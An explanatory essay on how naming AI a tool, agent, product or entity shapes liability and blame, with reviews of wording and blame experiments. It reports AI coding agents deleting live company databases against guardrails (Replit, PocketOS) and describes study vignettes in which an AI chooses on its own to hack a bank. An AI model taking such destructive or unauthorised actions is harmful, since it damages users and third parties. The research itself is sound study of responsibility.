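# How naming AI a tool, agent, product or entity affects who is held responsible for harm

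## Tool, agent, product, entity: four names and the rules behind them

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, lawyers ask who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate for it. Most other people ask who is to blame, meaning who did something morally wrong. The answers can differ, since a careful company may owe money while someone who behaved badly may not. AI makes both questions harder because several parties usually contribute to the result and none fully controls it. One company, the developer, builds the system. Another, the deployer, uses it or offers it to others, and then a member of its staff or of the public types in the instructions.

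Tool, agent, product and entity are the four names for AI systems that matter most for responsibility. Each comes from a part of life that has a settled rule about who is responsible for harm, and people who choose the word often apply that rule too, sometimes without noticing.

### Four names, four rules

A tool has no responsibility of its own, so calling an AI system a tool invites an inquiry into how carefully people made or used it. If a roofer drops a hammer on a passer-by, for example, the dispute is about the roofer's conduct, or the maker's if the head flew off the handle. The usual rule is negligence, which means liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm.

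The word "agent" suggests a different rule, vicarious liability, which is liability for the wrongs of another. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An employee at work is the familiar case. Where the rule applies, the principal's own care is no defence, so a parcel company whose driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist must pay even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver faultlessly. A principal is usually not liable for the driving of an independent contractor.

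A product is a thing supplied commercially, and its maker can be liable for harm caused by its defects. In its classic form, product liability is strict, meaning the victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If a toaster catches fire and burns a kitchen, the kitchen's owner must show that the toaster was defective and that the defect started the fire.

A limited company is the everyday example of an entity. It is a legal person, so it can own property, sue, be sued and owe damages in its own name, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they put in. Legal persons need not resemble human beings. The historian Yuval Noah Harari pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that New Zealand recognises rivers as legal persons and India recognises certain gods (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). Treating an AI as an entity in this sense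 means that the AI itself owes the damages and pays them out of whatever it owns.

### Three meanings of "agent"

Of the four words, "agent" causes the most trouble, because it has three meanings that run together in ordinary talk.

One sense of "agent" comes from grammar. In "the assistant deleted the records", the assistant is the agent because it does the acting in the sentence. Linguists call this agentive wording, and journalists use it freely. When an AI system wiped a company's database in April 2026, Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, wrote that it "decided, on its own accord" how to fix a problem. Some scholars object to such wording. Kajava and Sawhney (2023), in *Language of algorithms*, use the philosopher John Searle's distinction between behaviour, which anyone can observe, and action, which requires an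 agent with a will. On that view, writing that a machine "performs actions" credits it with agency it does not have.

Computer scientists use "agent" more specifically, to mean a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. A chatbot that drafts an email barely qualifies, while a coding assistant that reads an error message, picks a fix and runs the commands clearly does. The labels are still used loosely. Fortune (2025) reported in July that a system made by Replit had deleted a live company database, and the article called the system both a "tool" and an "AI agent" within a few lines.

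The legal concept of an agent is narrower than either. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which carries duties of loyalty. The principal must show assent to the agent's acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must consent to do so. Software cannot consent, so American agency law has treated a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

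"Agent" means different things in computer science and in law, so it is a mistake to argue that a deployer must pay because an AI agent deleted the records and principals answer for their agents. The deployer may still have to pay, but this argument doesn't establish that. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes where the two fields overlap. Both are concerned with incomplete instructions and with getting an agent to do what its principal wants and no more. Computer scientists have given much less thought to loyalty and to third parties, which are central to agency law. This gap matters for liability because the person with the claim is very often a third party.

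An essay in Communications of the ACM proposes changing the law so that sufficiently sophisticated programs count as legal agents of their principals, chiefly to protect the people who use and deal with them. The essay also has to call such a program an entity with legal standing, which suggests that applying the ordinary rule for legal agents to programs requires some of the rule for legal persons too.

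### One loss of 100,000 dollars

The four rules give different results on the same facts. For example, suppose a small business keeps its bookings with a software company. The software company (the deployer) uses an AI assistant, bought from a developer, to tidy its databases. The assistant deletes the business's records, and the business, which did nothing wrong, loses $100,000.

Something similar happened to PocketOS, a company that handles reservations for car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how the coding assistant Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, misread a routine task, causing a 30-hour outage for PocketOS and the rental firms that relied on it. The outcome was better than in the imaginary case because the cloud provider Railway helped recover the data, as PC Gamer reported.

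For simplicity, the comparison assumes that no contract settles liability in advance, though in practice one often does. It also assumes that the court treats lost records as damage it will compensate, though many courts hesitate to compensate purely financial losses in claims not based on a contract. In the "entity" row, a company that the AI itself runs, and that holds only 20,000 dollars, replaces the deployer.

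| Name | Whom the customer sues | What the customer must prove | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The deployer, the developer or both | A failure to take reasonable care, which caused the deletion | 100,000 dollars from whoever was careless; nothing if nobody was |
| Agent | The deployer, as principal | That the assistant's act was a wrong, done in the course of its work for the deployer | 100,000 dollars from the deployer, however careful it was |
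| Product | The developer, as maker | A defect in the assistant, which caused the deletion | 100,000 dollars from the developer, however careful it was; nothing if there was no defect |
| Entity | The AI-run company | That the company itself broke a legal duty | 20,000 dollars, with 80,000 unpaid |

Under the tool rule, the defendants hold most of the evidence. The customer needs to know whether the deployer let the assistant delete live data, and whether the deployer kept backups the assistant could not reach. A deployer that stored the only backup beside the original probably loses. If the deployer followed the developer's instructions and kept sensible safeguards, it probably wins, and the customer then has to show that the developer was careless in design or testing, which is even harder for an outsider. If both were careless, a judge or jury decides each one's share of the legal fault.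 If neither was, the customer bears the whole loss.

The agent rule spares the customer all of this, but vicarious liability holds one party responsible for a wrong that another committed. If a human clerk had deleted those files, a court would ask whether a reasonable clerk would have done so. For an assistant, it would have to borrow the clerk's standard or invent one, and apply it to something that cannot owe a duty. If a court is willing to do that, the customer has the simplest claim in the table. The deployer pays and may then try to recover the money from the developer under their contract.

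Under the product rule, liability depends on whether the product was "defective". An assistant that can erase a database without asking for confirmation could plausibly qualify. American courts often test a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. That is close to asking whether the designer took care, so the difference between strict liability and negligence can be smaller than it sounds. If the assistant did what its specification allowed, and the deployer ignored a clear warning not to connect it to live data, the customer is back to suing the deployer in negligence. The product rule also applies only if software counts as a product, a question American courts have had to face with chatbot apps.

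Under the entity rule, the customer wins the case but still loses 80,000 dollars. If nobody was careless and nothing was defective, the customer would get nothing under the tool and product rules, so 20,000 dollars is an improvement. The customer is worse off when the AI's company takes the place of a solvent defendant who would have paid in full. Calling the AI an entity doesn't settle whether the customer bears that loss. Lawmakers could let the customer sue the humans behind the company as well, or require the company to carry 100,000 dollars of insurance, and then the customer would get the full sum.

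In practice, nobody has to choose just one name. A customer can claim negligence by the deployer and a defect in the developer's product in the same lawsuit.

### When nobody had control

The customer's worst outcome under the tool rule, where everyone was careful and nobody pays, is close to a problem the philosopher Andreas Matthias set out in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. The division depends on control. A device's instructions, written or implied, give the user control over its normal behaviour, and the maker remains responsible for the rest.

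Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement. One of his examples is an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted this wait. The wait was also not a flaw in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The building's operator did not choose the wait either. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, so it faces a responsibility gap. For a growing class of harmful machine actions, it would be unjust to hold any human responsible because no human had enough control.

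This argument is strong on blame but weaker on liability. Matthias treats the two together, but the premise that responsibility requires control applies mostly to blame. The parcel company pays even though it had no control over its driver's foot on the pedal. Strict product liability likewise does not require proof that the maker could have foreseen the particular accident. So lawmakers who want the customer to receive the 100,000 dollars can use existing rules that do not depend on finding a blameworthy human.

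Even within negligence, the gap may be narrower than Matthias supposed. He argued that statistical knowledge, such as the share of lifts that run close to their best performance, does not guarantee against error and so does not answer the question of responsibility. But a defendant can be negligent without being able to predict the particular event. It is usually enough that harm of that general kind was foreseeable and a reasonable precaution was available. A deployer that knows assistants occasionally delete the wrong thing can keep a backup, even though it cannot predict when a mistaken deletion will happen.

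The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish drew attention to a nearly opposite danger, that people will find a human to blame whether or not that human had control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

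One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus aircraft, mishandled a recoverable stall. American headlines focused on the pilots. Readers had to read further down to learn that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that a braking system that might have stopped the car was switched off.

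Elish did not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer and its manufacturer. She suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had assigned fault, and because the technicians at the controls could not see that the machine had gone wrong. Her evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and their American press coverage, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She was writing about public perceptions, though she expected them to influence the law, partly through accident reports and partly because people who think they were at fault may never bring a claim.

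In the deleted-records case, the employee who typed the instruction that night is the obvious crumple zone, the person blamed for a failure they had little control over. Calling the assistant "just a tool" makes that outcome more likely, because when a tool causes harm, people look first at whoever was using it.

### The dispute over whether AI is an agent or a tool

Harari has made the case against the word "tool" to the largest audiences. In the Davos speech he said that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent." The person holding a knife decides whether it cuts salad or kills someone, he said, but AI is a knife that can decide for itself. He then argued that rivers, gods and corporations can be legal persons only because human trustees or executives make their decisions, whereas an AI could soon manage a bank account or file a lawsuit with no human behind it. He asked leaders whether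 their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, without recommending that they do so, and warned that others would settle the question if they waited.

The education researcher Anoush Margaryan had already answered him, after he made the same claim in a television interview. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, called his view erroneous and increasingly dominant. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on its own conduct and correct it, which current machines cannot do. She argued that talk of machine agency takes agency away from people and gives it to those who design and control the machines. The philosopher Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argued that the more people humanise these systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to avoid responsibility.

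The two sides are partly answering different questions. Harari claims that the system selects among actions nobody specified, and he seems right, since the PocketOS assistant was not carrying out anyone's decision to erase the database. Margaryan defines what it takes to be an agent in the full human sense. Her definition excludes AI, although "forethought" is a weaker reason to exclude it now that coding assistants plan and complete long tasks. Someone could accept both claims without contradiction, and neither settles who should pay.

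Software developers have had a similar argument, which shows that a speaker's choice of word reveals little about their view of responsibility. In October 2026 the programmer Rich Hickey argued that AI is automation and not a tool, because nobody can wield it. Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, replied that predictability is a quality of good tools, and that something hard to control can still be a tool. Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, objected to the idea that only the use matters. Brett Codes (2026), in *AI is not "just a tool"*, complained that the phrase excuses dangerous products and the irresponsible companies that make them, and preferred the word "product". Wasserziehr calls AI a tool to keep its makers in view, taking the word to mean a thing that somebody built, while Brett Codes rejects it for the same purpose, taking it to mean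 a thing whose user is responsible.

### How a name could change the outcome

People use many other names for AI besides these four. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey from the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and noted what each one brings to a policymaker's attention. He sorted them into five groups by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has.

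The four names fall into three of those groups. "Product" appears under what AI is, and directs attention to procurement and product safety. "Agent" appears under how AI works, and raises problems of incentives and incomplete instructions. "Tool" and "legal entity" both describe how people relate to AI. "Tool" implies no special relationship, only questions of reliability and engineering, while "legal entity" opens the possibility of partial personhood for practical reasons such as liability. One system can therefore have more than one name, such as "agent" for how it works and "product" for how a company sells it. Maas's list covers what each name implies but does not measure how often anybody acted on those implications.

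A name could do more than describe an AI system in three ways. One is by changing how people perceive the system, and so whom they blame. People already have their own pictures of AI, and *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for it from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Whether different wording would change their judgments is a separate question, and an experiment outside AI suggests that any effect may be modest. Maas cites a 2011 study in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The second group gave more weight to public-health remedies, but a majority in both still favoured law and order. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) cautions that researchers in this field have no consistent definition of a "frame", which can lead them to credit frames with effects that do not match the role the theory gives them.

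The second route is through the courts. Judges compare new technologies with older ones, and the comparison they choose can decide which rule applies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law of 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's developer may share some of that protection if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but is responsible for what it writes if the court treats it as a provider of its own content. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* suggests that this question may matter more than the copyright lawsuits over whether image generators are "collage tools" or "art inspectors".

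The third route is legislation. Once lawmakers write a name into a statute, it binds even people who were never persuaded by the comparison, and it continues to bind them after the technology changes. Maas's survey gives an example from arms control. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could carry them through space without technically placing them in orbit. Similarly, a statute that makes developers liable for defective "products" could fail to cover a harmful AI service, or could clearly cover it if the drafters included AI in the definition.

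A sceptic can accept that a name can affect responsibility in all three ways and still doubt that it often does. On this view, people first decide who should pay on other grounds, such as who could have prevented the harm or who can afford insurance, and then choose the name that fits. A judge who thinks the company should pay chooses a comparison that supports that result, and legislators who want developers to pay call AI a "product".

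English law offers the sceptic some support. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that issues non-binding statements on new technology, published its conclusions on AI harms in July 2026. Its draft had defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which the law firm CMS explains as meaning unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited control by users. That is close to Harari's description, but it did not lead the taskforce to recognise a new kind of defendant. The taskforce reasoned that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility must fall on others. Freshfields reports its central conclusion that English law can generally manage this without a wholly new regime. The statement is expert opinion rather than a decided case, although Legal IT Insider notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements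 on other technologies.

But companies plainly think names are worth fighting over. Social media firms have long insisted that they are technology companies, not media companies, because regulators treat the two differently. A sceptic would say that the firms are fighting over which rules apply, and that the name only stands for those rules. Testing which reading is right requires a comparison in which the facts stay the same and only the name changes. Courts and legislatures cannot rerun their decisions, so the nearest substitute is to remove the name from their reasoning and ask whether the result would still stand. Experimenters can make the comparison directly by describing the same accident to two groups of people in different words.

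## The Dr. A.I. experiment: whether wording alone moves blame

Other critics share Wasserziehr's worry that human-like language about AI helps companies avoid responsibility. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* objects that even some legislative text says tools "make" consequential decisions, as though nobody had designed or configured them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature overview, shares the worry but concedes that the effect of such framing still needs controlled research. Petersen and Almor tested the effect directly in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). They told two groups of students about the same medical accident, using agentive wording for one group and describing the AI as an instrument for the other.

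The Dr. A.I. experiment built on an earlier one about people. In 2011 the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had participants read about a Mrs. Smith, who reaches for a napkin and sets a tablecloth alight. Participants blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, when they read "she toppled the candle" than when they read "the candle toppled". Another team repeated the experiment in 2022 and got the same result. When the one described as acting is an AI, the wording could both add blame to the machine and take it from the company behind it.

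### Two versions of one accident

Both stories concern Dr. A.I., a language model that the company Health A.I. released in 2023 to give medical advice. In 2024 it recommended a dangerous home cure for a common cold. Several people who followed the advice went to hospital and one person died. The families are preparing a large lawsuit against Health A.I. The two stories differ in four places.

| Part of the story | Agentive version | Instrument version |
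|---|---|---|
| Who "captured widespread attention" | The language model | The company that created it |
| Purpose | Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" accurate advice | Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" accurate advice |
| Basis of the advice | "what it knew" about users | "the company's data" about users |
| The harm | Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure | A recommendation for the cure "was generated by Dr A.I." |

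The two versions describe nearly the same facts, but they differ in more than grammar. Only the agentive version calls the advice an error, and only the instrument version mentions the company's data. Both call the system "Dr. A.I.", a human title, even where the rest of the wording treats it as a device. Both end with a lawsuit against the company, which may have pointed every reader towards the same defendant.

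Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina. They dropped 35 who did not finish or could not recall the main facts, leaving 57 who had read the agentive version and 65 who had read the instrument version. Each student rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately from 1 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. The students also rated their own experience with AI and filled in a questionnaire that measures how readily a person sees human qualities in animals, objects and machines.

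### Flat averages and a significant model

The AI's average rating was not higher in the agentive group, and the company's was not lower, so the averages provide no evidence that agentive wording shifts blame from the company to the machine.

| Party | Agentive wording: mean (median) | Instrument wording: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 (72) | 69.3 (71) |
| AI | 49.9 (50) | 49.1 (50) |
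| Patients | 42.8 (41) | 42.1 (47) |

The AI's average blame differs by less than one point between the wordings, and the company's is almost three points higher under agentive wording, which was expected to protect it. The groups are small, so these estimates are imprecise. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of agentive wording runs from about 12 points lower to 13 points higher for the AI, and from about 5 points lower to 11 points higher for the company. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on blame of the AI, but a large average fall in blame of the company looks unlikely.

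Petersen and Almor argue that the averages are uninformative because the ratings bunch at a few values. This is a fair objection for the AI, on which the students disagreed sharply. Their most common rating was 0, followed by 50 and then 100, so an average of about 50 describes few of their views well. But the medians for the AI and the company, which are less sensitive to bunching at the extremes, changed as little between wordings as the averages did.

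They instead used ordinal regression, which relies only on the order of the ratings and estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a higher rating. For each party, they compared models with different combinations of wording, AI experience and questionnaire score, and kept the one that best balanced fit and simplicity. The chosen models for the AI and the company included an interaction term, which lets the effect of wording depend on the student's experience.

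Agentive wording raised responsibility ratings for the AI among students with little AI experience but not among those with more (p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor report that it lowered ratings for the company (p = 0.036), more strongly among students with more experience (p = 0.015). Nothing they measured predicted responsibility ratings for the patients.

A p-value of 0.03 means that, if wording had no effect, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about three times in a hundred. That is modest evidence even from a single planned test, and this analysis covered three parties, with several candidate models for each. A standard correction for three outcomes would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the interaction for the company meets that threshold.

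The company result has a more serious problem. In a model with an interaction, the figure for wording alone is normally the estimated effect at the zero point of the experience scale, which here would mean a student with almost no AI experience, not an average over all students. The interaction shows how that effect changes as experience rises. For the company, the wording figure is negative (z = −2.01) and the interaction is positive (z = 2.42), so a fall in blame among novices ought to shrink with experience and eventually reverse. Petersen and Almor say that it grew. Their model for the AI also has a negative wording figure and a positive interaction, and they describe a reversal there.

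Agentive wording may have *raised* blame of the company among novices, who made up most of the sample, and lowered it only among the more experienced students. This reading fits both the signs and the raw averages. If so, the paper's main practical warning, that agentive wording leads everyone to hold AI companies less responsible, would apply only to a minority of participants. The data are public, so a reanalysis could settle the question.

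Petersen and Almor also had no target sample size. They justified stopping at 122 participants by showing that the estimated effect had barely changed over the last fifteen. But adding fifteen people to more than a hundred cannot change an estimate very much, so the estimate can still be inaccurate even if it is stable.

The experiment gives some support to the claim that agentive wording leads inexperienced readers to blame an AI more. It does not establish that companies escape blame as a result.

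### Why grammar might matter: mind perception

The usual explanation for such effects is mind perception, which means seeing a mind in something. Psychologists divide it into two parts. Agency, in this sense, is the capacity to plan, make decisions and be aware of what is going on. Experience is the capacity to feel. People tend to see a little agency in machines and almost no experience.

Mind perception matters for blame because people blame those who could have foreseen the harm and acted differently, so something that seems to plan can seem blameworthy. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, argues that perceived experience matters as well, because someone has to understand feelings to grasp what a harmful act does to its victims. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reviews earlier work in which people blamed a human-like robot more than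 a machine-like one for a failed task.

On Petersen and Almor's account, agentive wording leads readers to attribute a mind to an AI system when they have no better explanation of how it works. A novice who does not know how a chatbot produces its answers will accept a sentence saying that it "tried" or "knew". Someone more familiar with the technology already has a mechanical explanation and does not need to imagine a mind.

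The evidence that familiarity with AI affects blame is stronger than the evidence that wording does. The quarter of students with the least AI experience gave the AI an average of 59.6 points, and the quarter with the most gave it 33.8. That gap is about 26 points, while the two wordings differed by less than one point. Experience had no correlation with ratings of the company, so the more experienced students did not blame the company more instead.

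The experiment did not assign experience at random, so the more experienced students may have differed in other ways. They were also not experts. The median self-rating was 10 out of 100, so "high experience" here means high for a first- or second-year undergraduate. The questionnaire on seeing human qualities in things did not predict anyone's ratings, which does not fit well with an explanation based on mind perception. Petersen and Almor reply that other researchers have also found the questionnaire poor at predicting judgments about a specific case.

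### Dividing blame and rating it separately

Joo tested mind perception more directly, by giving the AI a personality. In one experiment, participants read about a university whose AI decided the order in which medical workers received COVID-19 vaccines, or about an AI that censored important news. For half of them, the AI had a name and personal details. The vaccine system was called Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee, owns a dog and loves Star Wars, all of which is irrelevant to how well it distributes vaccines.

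The 163 participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. The AI's rating rose from 2.36 to 3.03 when it had a personality, a statistically significant increase. The company's rating also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, as did the programmers', from 5.78 to 6.13, but neither of these increases was significant. Petersen and Almor, who also used separate ratings, found the same slight rise for the company in their raw averages.

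In another of Joo's experiments, 101 participants read about a video company whose AI showed violent clips to a three-year-old, and they divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties. Half of them read that the AI was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar.

| Party | Share with a personality | Share without |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Company | 23.2% | 29.5% |
| Team managing the AI | 30.1% | 31.0% |
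| Programmer | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Government | 11.1% | 11.2% |

This time the company's share fell by about six percentage points, but the result is statistically borderline. Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.045. The ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Joo also described Tony as having situational awareness and being able to "make intentional decisions", so the description changed what people were told about the system's abilities as well as the wording.

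The two experiments got different results partly because they measured blame differently. When the shares must add up to 100, participants can only give points to the AI by taking them from someone else. On separate scales, they can blame Tay somewhat without blaming the university any less. So a fall in the company's share does not necessarily mean that participants thought the company behaved better. Joo urges caution because the results depend on how the researcher measures blame. The scenarios also differed, so the measure may not explain the whole contrast.

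Jurors in many American states make both kinds of judgment. They decide whether each defendant was negligent and whether that negligence caused the harm, and finding against one defendant does not prevent them from finding against another. Then they divide the fault into percentages, which can determine how much each party pays. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses this kind of division with mock jurors. If Joo's results carried over to a courtroom, a lawyer who talked about the AI as if it were a colleague would gain little when jurors decided whether the company was at fault, but could gain something when they divided the fault.

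In the case of the business that lost $100,000 when an AI assistant deleted its records, the deployer's bill would fall from about $29,500 to $23,200 if jurors treated the deployer as Joo's participants treated the video company. The AI's share would rise from $5,800 to $10,200, but the AI has no money to pay it. All of this depends on jurors being able to assign the AI a percentage. If the court leaves the AI off the verdict form, jurors who blame it have to assign that blame to someone else.

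### Tests that found little or nothing

*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a study from Vanderbilt University, came close to repeating the Dr. A.I. experiment. Participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose incorrect medical advice cost a user money. The adviser was an AI described in humanised narration, an AI described in mechanical narration, or a human. The style of narration made no significant difference, but participants blamed the human adviser less than the AI. Those who saw deeper human qualities in the AI also blamed the platform less, which agrees with Joo's correlations but doesn't show that the narration caused it.

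*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, with an analysed sample of 815 Americans without a computer science background. Most of them read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, which the researchers had edited into a human-like version and a neutral one. One group read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after the reading, participants were given short accounts of harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most to least responsible.

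The language had no detectable effect on any of the three rankings. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data for the AI's ranking were about seven times as likely if the language had no effect as if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. The Bayes factors for the user and the developer were between six and seven. This is moderate evidence of little or no effect, which is more informative than only failing to detect one.

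Hou and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite test Petersen and Almor's claim, because it changed the language of the background reading but not of the accounts of harm. Rankings are also a coarse measure, since a participant can become much more critical of the developer without changing the order. A fifth group, which read alarming articles about AI catastrophe, became much more negative about AI's effect on society, but its rankings of users and developers hardly changed either. Reading material may do little to change people's views on who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake.

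Petersen (2025), a doctoral dissertation that extends the earlier work with further experiments and eye tracking, offers some useful support for the original claim. It found that agentive wording can raise the AI's perceived responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. The wording was especially likely to affect how readers saw the AI if they already tended to humanise it. But this evidence comes from the same researcher and concerns responsibility assigned to the AI, which was already the better-supported half of the claim.

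*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a July 2026 paper by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group, tested something closer to a name. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the researchers gave 1,261 managers identical documents containing deliberate errors, and varied only whether an "AI tool", an "AI employee" or a human employee had supposedly written them. Among the roughly 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, the label "AI employee" instead of "AI tool" reduced the number of errors caught by 16% and shifted perceived accountability from the manager to the AI. The label had little effect on the other managers.

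This result appeared in only one subgroup, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, it complicates the idea that familiarity with AI protects people from the effects of wording. Managers at these organisations were used to AI as a kind of colleague, and a label that matched their employer's practice changed how they worked. The result also suggests that calling AI an "employee" can make harm more likely, because managers check its drafts less carefully. Blame experiments cannot detect this effect, which occurs before anybody asks who is responsible.

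### The portrait that "created itself"

An older study about art shows the clearest effect of calling an AI an agent. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine learning system, for $432,500, over forty times its initial estimate. Christie's had advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose published code Obvious had apparently adapted, received nothing.

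Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave participants a story based on this sale. One version presented the AI as a human artist's tool, and the other presented it as an artist itself. Participants who read the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When dividing a $400,000 award or fine among the humans involved, they also assigned a larger share to the technologist and a smaller share to the artist.

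In a liability dispute, the artist would be the user and the technologist would be on the developer's side. Describing the AI as an agent therefore moved responsibility towards the people who built it, the opposite of what critics of such wording fear. The result might differ if the technologist were a company instead of an individual, or if the AI had made a fatal medical recommendation instead of a portrait. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that such wording always helps an AI's maker.

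Epstein and colleagues also acknowledged that their "agent" version both used human-like language and described the AI as acting independently, so they could not tell which had changed people's judgments. If participants believed that the AI had done more of the work and the artist less, it was sensible to give the artist less responsibility, because they were judging a different set of facts. Testing this requires experiments that change what the system does rather than how the story describes it, as in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026).

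## The bank-hacking experiments: how blame follows the AI's autonomy

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado reversed the design of the wording experiments by calling the system "a powerful, multipurpose AI" in every story and changing what it did. People in Britain and the United States read about a theft from the fictional Zonda National Bank. They rated how much everyone involved had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it, using a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each question.

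### Who chose to rob the bank

In Study 1, a user, Henry Brown, asks the AI to "generate money quickly". The AI works out for itself that hacking bank accounts is the most efficient way, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. The 50 participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and Brown 45. When they explained their ratings, they most often mentioned what each party intended or could foresee (26% of responses), then autonomy (20%), then the breaking of a moral or legal norm (18%). It's hard to tell which consideration matters most, because only the AI in the story intended the crime, acted autonomously and committed it.

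Study 2 varied how much the AI decided on its own. Between 52 and 56 people read each version. In one, Brown tells the AI to get the money by infiltrating accounts at Zonda. In another, he makes the same vague request as in Study 1. In the last, he asks for nothing and only confides his political ambitions to the AI, which concludes that money would bring influence and robs the bank.

| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
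|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

When the AI chose to hack instead of Brown, his score fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 27. Letting the AI choose the goal as well changed neither score by more than a point. With groups this small, a difference of about ten points could have gone undetected, but even that would be far smaller than the effect of who chose the crime.

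The AI did the hacking in all three versions, but when Brown ordered it, participants saw Brown as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado cite an earlier experiment with two human beings, in which people generally saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause. The suggested explanation for the difference is that a human accomplice can refuse, while an AI under orders seems to have less freedom to do so.

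Carro and Lagnado also say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible when the AI acted on its own. This doesn't really answer Matthias, who argued that blaming a human in such cases would be *unjust*. Participants gave Brown an average of 49 points for a conversation about his political career, which is close to the kind of judgment Matthias had in mind. They disagreed widely about him, though, and many blamed him much less than the average.

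### The same crime with the roles swapped

Study 3 reversed the roles. In one version, the AI orders Brown to infiltrate the accounts and he does so without its help. In the other, the AI tells him to generate money quickly and he decides himself to hack the accounts. Together, Studies 2 and 3 give a human score and an AI score for each role in the theft.

| Role in the theft | Blame when a human does it | Blame when an AI does it |
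|---|---|---|
| Asks only for quick money | 50 | 26 |
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Decides to hack, and does it | 94 | 74 |

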